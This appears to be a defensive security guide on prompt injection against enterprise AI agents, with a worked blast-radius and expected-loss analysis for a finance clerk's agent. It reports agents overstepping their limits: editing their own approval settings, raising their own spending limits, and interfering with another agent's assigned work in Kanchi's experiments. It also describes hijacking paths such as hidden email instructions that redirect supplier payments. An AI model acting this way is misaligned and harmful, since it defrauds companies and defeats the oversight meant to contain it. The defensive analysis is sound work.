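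A few large changes can still matter more than hundreds of small ones when they affect products as widely used as Slack and Dropbox. During the study, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number of tools that can write rose from 3 to 10. By the end, four of its tools were marked "destructive", up from none.

PromptArmor, which sells software that monitors connectors, writes that such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. That seems too strong for Slack, because OpenAI announced new Slack actions on 19 June and said some would need further approval from a Slack administrator.

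OpenAI also lets administrators choose what happens when an app gains new actions: enable them all, enable only the read actions, or disable them all until someone reviews them. The last option is the safest, but employees have to wait for useful features. It also covers only new actions, so it may miss a rewritten description that changes when the model uses an action the company has already enabled. PromptArmor counted 1,127 rewritten descriptions and found 283 connectors that had begun to put their own instructions into the model's input, which gives their developers a way to influence the agent.

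### Approval gates and the people who answer them

The fix for AgentForger closed the link that outsiders had used, but builders could still turn off approval for some apps by choosing "Never ask". OpenAI did not change that option, or the default of asking before writes, between mid-June and late October.

A workspace-wide approval setting does not change this. OpenAI introduced one on 8 June, the day it fixed AgentForger, though its release notes do not connect the two. By November, the choices ranged from asking before every read or change to allowing low-risk actions automatically. But OpenAI says that these settings, including confirmation for reads, apply to ChatGPT conversations, and that Workspace Agents follow the settings their builders chose. An administrator who selects "Always ask" for the workspace may wrongly believe that every agent will ask for approval.

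An approval gate can stop a forged message or a changed calendar entry, but only if the person who sees the request notices something wrong. Suppose the clerk's agent asks for approval 40 times a day, or 800 times in a month of 20 working days, and one of the 800 requests comes from an attacker. If she approves everything without reading it, she will be right 799 times, and so she will learn to assume that the requests are safe.

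Attackers already exploit this kind of fatigue at login. In September 2022, someone with an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. According to Uber, the contractor did not approve the resulting login requests at first, but eventually accepted one.

People don't ignore every warning, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through a third. In both browsers, users clicked through less than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Neither the Uber case nor the browser study involved AI agents, and the two browsers have different users. Still, the large differences suggest that the kind of warning and its design matter, so a few specific approval requests may work better than many routine ones.

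OpenAI's "Custom" setting lets a builder require approval for some write actions and not for others. The clerk's agent could file messages without asking but wait for approval before sending one. The approval request should show the actual recipient and text, since a hijacked agent could describe them misleadingly. Requiring approval works badly for an agent that runs overnight, because the work stops until someone answers, so builders of such agents have a strong reason to choose "Never ask".

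An approval check doesn't help if the agent can turn it off. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes attacks on coding agents that were allowed to write certain files. Hidden instructions made the agent edit its own settings file and add more dangerous tools to the approved list. The agents that raised their own spending limits in the Cornell Tech and Yale tests had the same weakness. Approval settings should therefore be stored where the agent's tools cannot change them and text from outsiders cannot reach them. In AgentForger, outside text did reach them, because the attacker's link gave instructions to the software that builds agents.

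### Permission for this recipient, amount or account

Allowing an agent to send email or change a supplier's record does not determine which recipients or bank accounts are acceptable. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) calls the list of tools an agent may use a capability gate. It uses "authorization" to mean a separate decision about each call and the values in it.

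The paper examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a tool call are permitted. Developers can add such a check. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's servers may make further checks.

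To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock shop with LangChain and gave it a call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. The call was written in advance, in place of a live model's output, so that the test would run the same way each time. LangChain carried it out. The same call failed when it first had to pass through ScopeGate, a program by the same author that sits between the model and its tools. ScopeGate allows a call to tool t only if

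t ∈ T, and aₖ ∈ Aₖ for every restricted value k, and 0 ≤ x ≤ c.

Here T is the set of permitted tools, aₖ is a value in the call, such as an account number, and Aₖ is the list of permitted values for it. The last condition applies to payments and keeps the amount x at or below a ceiling c. Some calls also need a unique key, which prevents the same action from running twice. ScopeGate refuses any call that doesn't meet these conditions, and no model takes part in the decision.

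| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 forbidden calls, some with disguised names or odd values | All refused |
| 40 attempts by a model that saw why each earlier call had failed | 29 forbidden calls refused, 9 malformed, 2 harmless calls allowed |
| 10 legitimate calls | All allowed |
| 10 trials with each of three models tricked into redirecting a payout | Every model tried it every time, and ScopeGate refused every time |

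The perfect scores are unsurprising, because a program that compares an account number with a list should get the answer right. The author also tested his own tool, and ten legitimate calls are too few to tell us much about how often it would obstruct real work. Such programs can still have bugs. An early version of ScopeGate checked only whether an amount was too high, so it accepted "not a number", a special value that is neither above nor below any ceiling.

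Suppose the clerk's agent can update supplier records, and the record for a supplier called Harlow Print lists an account ending in 4417. An email with hidden instructions arrives in Harlow's name.

1. The agent reads the email and calls the tool that changes bank details, with Harlow as the supplier and an account ending in 9020.
2. The capability gate passes the call, because the agent may use this tool.
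3. A check of the format passes it too, because the account number has the right number of digits.
4. The authorization check finds only the account ending in 4417 on Harlow's verified list and refuses the call.

If Harlow really has changed banks, the check will block that call as well. Someone has to telephone Harlow on the number on file and add the new account to the verified list before the agent can use it. The agent still saves the company some typing, but it can no longer change a payee based on an email alone.

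ScopeGate's published procedure checks the supplier's name and account separately, each against its own list, so a call that combines Harlow's name with another supplier's verified account could pass. An attacker who controls a small supplier's account could use this to collect payments meant for Harlow, unless the company checks the name and account as a pair. The ceiling also applies to each payment separately. With a ceiling of $50,000, five different payments of $49,000 would pass unless another control adds them up.

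OpenAI's action constraints apply the same idea to Workspace Agents. A builder can, for example, let an agent email only one domain or read only one Google Doc. Limiting email to the company's domain would have stopped a reply like the one Pinchy sent to "Dan" at his Gmail address. It would not stop a false payment request to the company's own finance team, because that address is permitted and a builder can't list every sentence an email may acceptably contain.

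The builder describes a constraint in ordinary language, a model turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the result. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of such a policy should come from a model, even in draft. Most companies won't want to be that strict, but a rule meant for "our suppliers" could come out broader than the builder intended, so the builder should review it carefully.

The workspace-wide limits that administrators could set in April would also restrict a forged agent. But the November page's instructions on app actions do not mention these limits, so a company should confirm that they are still available before relying on them.

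### What an agent may do and what someone asked it to do

An agent can call a permitted tool with permitted values and still do something it wasn't asked to do. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, November 2026) defines a violation as a change that the platform lets an agent make but that is outside its assigned task. If the clerk's agent has Mail.Send, the platform lets it send an email in her name, but doing so would be a violation because she only asked for a summary.

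Kanchi tested this without any hijacking. Two agents running on the same model shared a simulated system for releasing software or handling security incidents. Each had its own assignment, but the platform let it change the other agent's work. In the main experiment, Kanchi did 52 runs per condition with each of three models.

No agent interfered when its list of possible actions left out the other agent's work, even though it still had the tool to interfere. GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52 when the list included that work, rewards were competitive and the benefit of interfering was spelled out. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs. Their stated reason for not interfering was usually harm or unfairness, and less often that the work belonged to someone else.

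Kanchi then added a monitor that compared each call with a record of assignments. On the incident system, interference had occurred in 3 of 40 runs with GLM-5, 27 with Sonnet 4.5 and 24 with DeepSeek. The monitor reduced all three counts to zero, as its design guaranteed. More usefully, the other agent also stopped missing deadlines it could have met, which had happened in 15 of Sonnet's runs and 14 of DeepSeek's.

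The monitor couldn't catch an agent that exaggerated the urgency of its own incident to move up the queue, because the agent was allowed to rate that incident. An office agent could do similar harm by telling the clerk that an attacker's bank account is Harlow's, as in Bargury's 2024 demonstration. No permission, value limit or record of assignments would flag the answer, because the agent was reading and summarising invoices, as she had asked.

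A record of assignments also takes work to maintain. Permissions usually follow a person's role and change slowly, while tasks can change every hour. An agent built for one recurring job is easier to restrict than a general assistant that gets a different request each time.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Besides checking the final tool call, two designs from 2025 track where information came from. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, researchers from Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. The first sees the employee's request but not the emails, and writes a short program for the task. The second extracts information from the emails but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records each value's source and who may see it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

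If the clerk asks for a summary of this week's supplier emails to be sent to her manager, CaMeL sets those steps before either model reads an email. Text hidden in an email therefore can't add a search for passwords or a second recipient. It can still make the summary wrong, because the second model has to read the emails.

In AgentDojo, the set of simulated offices and banks that CAISI also used, agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL's guarantees in place and 84% without CaMeL. Someone also has to write the policies, and if the software asks the employee whenever a policy blocks a step, approval fatigue becomes a problem again.

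The same year, Microsoft researchers described FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels information by how confidential it is and how far its source can be trusted. These labels carry over to derived text, so a summary of an outsider's email is also untrusted. FIDES can keep untrusted text from reaching the planning model and block sensitive actions that such text has influenced. This is difficult to apply in an office because so much work depends on outsiders' emails. A strict rule would stop the clerk's agent from paying any invoice that arrived by email, while a looser rule would need someone to define the exceptions correctly.

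Neither design removes the need for a verified list of bank accounts. If the clerk asks the agent to pay Harlow's invoice, the agent still has to look up the account number. CaMeL's record would show that the number came from an email, but a policy is needed to rule out email as a source.

Later work looks at the purpose or effect of an action as well as its source. Kanchi points to DelegateGuard, which ties an agent's permissions to a purpose, and Sentinel, which checks what state an action would leave the affected system in. Kanchi considers extending such checks to agents that compete with one another an open problem. OpenAI's documentation for Workspace Agents describes approvals and limits on values, but no labels that follow information from an email to a later action.

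### Logs and their delay

Logs can reduce how long an attacker has, but they don't prevent the first harmful action. Nearly all events reach OpenAI's logs within 30 minutes. If a company's security software collects those logs only once an hour, an event could be 90 minutes old before anyone sees it. A forged agent on a five-minute schedule would have run about 18 times by then.

Companies can also look for dangerous settings before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's compliance interface for Enterprise and Edu customers gives the full configuration of every agent. An administrator could list the agents that write without approval and ask each owner why. If someone's first agent runs on a frequent schedule without approvals, the administrator should call them the day it appears.

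Administrators can delete a suspicious agent from the admin console. Deletion is permanent, so they should first save its configuration, which may show what the attacker asked for and where the results went. They also need logs from Microsoft, Google or Slack, because direct calls with a stolen token do not appear in OpenAI's.

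## A worked example: the blast radius of one finance employee's agent

How useful a control is depends on what the agent can reach, and a company can work out the agent's reach before an attack. Suppose the accounts clerk handles supplier invoices at a 300-person company and has built a ChatGPT workspace agent. Every five minutes, the agent checks for new invoices, answers suppliers' questions and posts reminders to colleagues in Slack.

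The agent has no connection to the finance system. A colleague, the payments officer, updates suppliers' bank details there and can release payments of up to $60,000 without a second approver. All figures about this company, including the probabilities, are illustrative, so the method matters more than the totals.

### What the agent can read and do

The first step is to list the data the agent can use. Besides the connected apps, OpenAI says an agent may draw on its instructions, attached files, files it has produced and, where the company allows it, a memory of earlier runs.

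| Connector | What the agent can read (illustrative) | What it can do | Approval | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook mail | The clerk's mailbox and the shared invoices mailbox | Send and file messages | Never asks | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Slack | 140 channels and her direct messages | Post messages | Never asks | OpenAI, Slack |
| Calendar | Her calendar | Create and change events | Always asks | OpenAI, Microsoft |
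| SharePoint | 40 sites | Create and edit documents | Always asks | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| None (the agent's own memory) | Notes from earlier runs | Add and change notes | Never asks | OpenAI |

The agent can read 184 places, counting each mailbox, channel, calendar and site as one place and all her direct messages as one more. The count excludes the memory.

The approval column should record what the software enforces. *Bounded Agents* warns that an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is no substitute for an approval gate, because a model can ignore it. If the clerk had merely told her agent to check with her before sending anything, the entry for Outlook would still be "Never asks".

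If an attacker's email gets the agent to save a false instruction in its memory, deleting the email will not remove the instruction. OpenAI's logs record when an agent reads or changes its memory, so an administrator can check them for this.

### From the inventory to a graph

The company then draws what an attacker could reach from each entry. In the paths below, a single arrow (→) marks a read, write or login that the agent or attacker can carry out alone, and a double arrow (⇒) marks a step that depends on a person's decision.

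- Agent → Slack → database login → reporting database → access key → invoice-scanning service
- Agent → shared mailbox → old password → Harlow Print's customer portal
- Agent → shared mailbox → password-reset link → Harlow Print's customer portal
- Agent → clerk's mailbox → finance-system password (no further)
- Agent → message in the clerk's name ⇒ payments officer ⇒ payment
- Agent → false answer ⇒ clerk ⇒ payments officer ⇒ payment
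- Agent → message in the clerk's name ⇒ IT technician ⇒ ticketing system

The calculation starts with direct reach, which is the 184 places. Someone searching them would find three passwords. IT staff posted the database login in a Slack channel during an outage, a colleague emailed the portal password to the shared mailbox, and the clerk once sent herself her finance-system password.

The database and the portal require only a password. The finance system also requires a code from the clerk's phone, which the agent cannot read, so the agent cannot log in. The database contains a key to the service that scans paper invoices, but that service holds only copies of invoices, and searching them adds nothing new. The agent can therefore use credentials to reach three further systems, the database, the portal and the scanning service.

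The earlier formula for found credentials extends to every kind of step. If Nₜ is everything the attacker has after round t, then

Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ ∪ {v : some step leads to v and needs only things in Nₜ}.

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing to the set. Loops in the graph don't keep it running, because returning to a mailbox the attacker already has does not enlarge the set.

Last, the company considers what the attacker could reach by deceiving people. The payments officer might act on a forged message, or the clerk might pass on false bank details that her own agent gave her. An IT technician might enter his login on a fake page, which would give the attacker access to the ticketing system. Each success can reveal more credentials, so the company has to repeat the search. In this example, the only credential in the tickets is the database login, which the attacker already has, so the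 search ends.

### What earlier attack graphs support

Security researchers have long used this kind of calculation. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, mapped the accounts, security groups and computers of one very large organisation as a graph, with an arrow from one item to another if whoever controls the first can control the second. An attacker starting from any one of 981 of 1,000 randomly sampled computers could have reached more than 1,000 others by repeatedly using the accounts of people logged in to each. They called this an "identity snowball attack" and suggested that an attacker might search an employee's email for the names of further machines.

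*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) also calculates reach by stepping repeatedly between users and the computers they can access. The tool BloodHound has since made graphs of these connections widely available. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes analysing them as standard practice in enterprise security.

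Heat-ray's graph does not represent steps that need several things at once, such as a password and a phone code, but the clerk's graph must. *ATAG* (2025), which applies attack graphs to applications built from AI agents, handles such steps by listing each step's preconditions. The result of one step can then supply a precondition of the next.

Data theft also takes a combination of abilities, as in Willison's lethal trifecta. *Bounded Agents* tests software that checks the combination as well as each action. In tests that forced an agent to attempt data theft, the software cut the theft success rate from 75–100% to zero in all four simulated settings. It also lowered agents' task completion rate by about 9 to 14 percentage points.

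The system records past actions only within a single session, and the paper assumes that an attacker cannot work across sessions. That assumption might not hold for the clerk's agent. If every five-minute run counts as a new session, the agent could read a document in one run, save part of it to memory and send that part in the next.

### How likely a false payment is

An attack graph shows that a false payment is possible but not how likely it is. In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Singhal and Ou (2011) give each step a probability of success once its preconditions are met. The probabilities multiply along a single path. In one of their examples, an intruder has a 0.2 chance of taking over a web server and then a 0.6 chance of taking over the database behind it, so the chance of taking over both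 is 0.12.

A forged message to the payments officer could involve the steps below. The values are illustrative, and each is conditional on the steps above it succeeding.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Expected yearly loss if only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone hijacks the agent during the year | 0.5% | 4% | 30% | $11–$675 |
| The agent finds a suitable invoice and sends the request | 20% | 50% | 80% | $36–$144 |
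| The payments officer changes the bank details | 2% | 10% | 30% | $18–$270 |
| Nobody stops the payment before release | 50% | 75% | 90% | $60–$108 |

With the middle values and the largest payment the officer can release alone, the expected loss is

0.04 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.75 × $60,000 = $90 a year.

Using every low value gives 60 cents, and using every high value gives $3,888. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, because all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. The errors could be partly linked, though. An attacker skilled enough to hijack the agent may also write better requests, so the officer's 10% has to describe her response to that attacker, not to an average fraudster.

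The chance of a hijack is the least certain input, so it changes the answer most, by a factor of 60. FrontierBreach gives success rates for attacks that an agent encounters, but there is no published figure for how many attacks a finance clerk's agent encounters in a year.

The officer's response changes the answer by a factor of 15, and the estimate of it is largely a guess. Singhal and Ou had the same difficulty. Their network includes a secretary who might visit a malicious website. They put the chance at 0.8 but say that users of the method must supply their own figure, and they suggest asking the system's administrator how likely staff are to make such a mistake. A company could get a better estimate by sending its own finance team a simulated request to change bank details, although a small team would give only a rough rate.

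The payment can also go wrong without a forged message. Suppose that a hijacked agent has a 10% chance of giving the clerk a false account number when she needs one, and that there is a 20% chance that she passes it on and the officer enters it. With the same 75% chance that nobody stops the payment, this path adds

0.04 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75 × $60,000 = $36 a year.

The two paths add up to $126. Adding them overstates the risk if both would steal the same payment, but here the difference is less than $2. The error grows with larger probabilities. In Singhal and Ou's largest example, an intruder has a 0.12 chance of reaching a database through the web server alone and a 0.43 chance through staff computers alone. The combined chance is 0.47, rather than the 0.55 you get by adding them, because the paths overlap and end with the same attack on the database.

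### Expected loss and the worst case

An expected loss of $126 a year from payment fraud would not by itself justify an expensive security product for this one agent. With 50 similar agents, the expected loss would be $6,300. Both figures leave out the harm from stolen documents and passwords, which could be larger.

The company can use the worst case to judge what loss it could survive. One deceived officer can lose $60,000 in a single payment, regardless of the probabilities. The company can lower that figure by reducing the amount she may release alone. The total loss can exceed $60,000 because the false account stays in Harlow Print's record until someone corrects it. If Harlow complains only after three such payments, the company will have lost $180,000.

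Reported losses suggest that $60,000 is not exaggerated. The average loss from business email compromise in the FBI's 2025 data was about twice that, and 86% of the reported transactions for this fraud were wire or ACH transfers, the kind the payments officer makes. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million. Its bank was able to recall the transfer because the receiving account had already been frozen over a fraud the month before.

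If the clerk's company let one person release $6 million, the expected loss from the forged-message path would rise from $90 to $9,000 a year with the same probabilities. The payment limit therefore belongs in the inventory even though the agent has no access to the finance system.

### How long the attacker has

The clerk's agent runs every five minutes, like the forged agent in Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*. OpenAI groups log entries into windows of roughly ten minutes, and an entry can take 30 minutes to appear. If each run takes less than five minutes, six runs can finish before the first one appears in the log.

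That could be enough for the agent to do everything the attacker needs from it. With one task per run, as in Zenity Labs' tests, the agent could map the organisation, look for invoices, search for passwords and write to the payments officer in four runs. The fourth would start 15 minutes after the first. By the time anything appears in the log, defenders may be able to stop only the steps that depend on people.

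The rest of the response takes longer. These times are illustrative, apart from OpenAI's 30-minute figure.

| Step | During the working day | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| The first run appears in the log | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Security software collects the log | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Someone reads the alert | 15 minutes | 16 hours |
| An administrator disables the agent | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
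| Staff revoke tokens and replace exposed passwords | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Staff warn colleagues | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| **Total** | **1 hour 20 minutes** | **24 hours 30 minutes** |

The attacker gets 8 runs during the day, or 222 overnight, before the administrator disables the agent. Both figures assume that something in the log triggers an alert. This agent reads invoices and writes to colleagues all day, so a forged message may look like its normal work.

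Disabling the agent leaves the forged message in the officer's inbox, so warning her should be the first step, although the table lists it last. If whoever reads the alert phones her immediately, she will learn of the forgery after 30 minutes instead of 80 during the day, and after 17.5 hours instead of 24.5 overnight. If she has already released the payment, she can call the bank sooner.

OpenAI advises administrators to agree on approval, rollback and incident response before widely deploying agents that can write to other systems. The plan for the clerk's agent should include the payments officer's phone number.

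### The same agent after four changes

The company now considers four changes:

- **Fewer places.** The agent keeps both mailboxes and the calendar but has access to only 12 Slack channels and three SharePoint sites. It can no longer read direct messages.
- **Approved internal messages.** The agent may write only to colleagues, and the clerk has to approve each message. Suppose she would wrongly approve one forged request in five.
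- **Secrets replaced.** IT staff search everything the agent can read, replace every working password and key they find and remove the old messages. They also replace the key in the database.
- **Call-backs.** The payments officer calls the supplier before changing bank details. Suppose this check fails one time in ten, mostly because she skips it.

The results below are illustrative too.

| | Before | Fewer places | Approved internal messages | Secrets replaced | Call-backs | All four |
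|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the agent can read | 184 | 18 | 184 | 184 | 184 | 18 |
| Further systems that credentials open | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Whom it can message without approval | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody |
| Expected payment loss per year | $126 | $126 | $54 | $126 | $13 | $5 |
| Largest single payment | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

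Removing 90% of the places doesn't change the payment estimate, because the agent still needs the invoices mailbox for its job and the attacker needs little else. This is a weakness of measuring blast radius by counting. *MemSentry* (2026), a framework for detecting malicious instructions in agents' memory, measures an attack's radius as the share of a system's components it affects. If the clerk's company had 2,000 mailboxes, channels, calendars and sites, the agent's share would fall from 9.2% to 0.9%. That would be real progress against data theft, but the risk to Harlow's next payment would stay the same.

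Call-backs reduce the payment estimate most because both paths to a payment require the officer to change bank details. Message approval affects only the forged request, because when the agent gives the clerk a false account number, it sends no message for her to approve.

Dunagan and colleagues found a similar difference between changes that look important and changes that block many paths. They tried a rule of thumb, which was to remove administrator rights from security groups that had many members and controlled many computers. An attacker could still have launched a large attack from more than half of the 1,000 sampled computers. When their software chose changes by their effect on the whole graph, the number of such computers fell from 981 to 41. Some remained partly because administrators with wide powers still have to log in somewhere.

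The company should recalculate the blast radius after each change. For example, replacing the portal password removes one path into the portal, but Harlow still sends password-reset links to the shared mailbox, where the agent can read them. To close that path, the company could ask Harlow to require a second factor or send the links to a mailbox the agent cannot read.

All four changes make the clerk's work harder. She has to send the replies to suppliers herself, and the Slack reminders wait until she approves them. The company might decide to keep automatic replies to known suppliers and rely on call-backs to protect payments. It can use the table to compare those options, but the result depends on whether staff follow the procedure. If the officer's check failed half the time instead of one time in ten, the expected loss with all four changes would be $27, about twice the figure for properly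 made call-backs alone.

### What the attacker can still do

With all four changes in place, a false answer to the clerk accounts for two thirds of the remaining $5.40 in expected payment losses, up from less than a third of the original $126. The company could reduce that loss further by telling staff to take bank details only from the finance system, never from the agent.

The attacker can still map much of the organisation, because the agent keeps its access to both mailboxes and the calendar. The approval gate would stop the agent from emailing this information out without the clerk's consent, but with a flaw like EchoLeak it could leak through one of the agent's answers. A criminal could then send a well-informed payment request from an outside address. The $5.40 estimate excludes any payment made this way, because it covers only two other paths.

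The completed inventory and graph would be even more useful to the attacker than the mailboxes. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail because such data is "a map for how to compromise these machines". The clerk's company should store its inventory and graph where none of its agents can read them.
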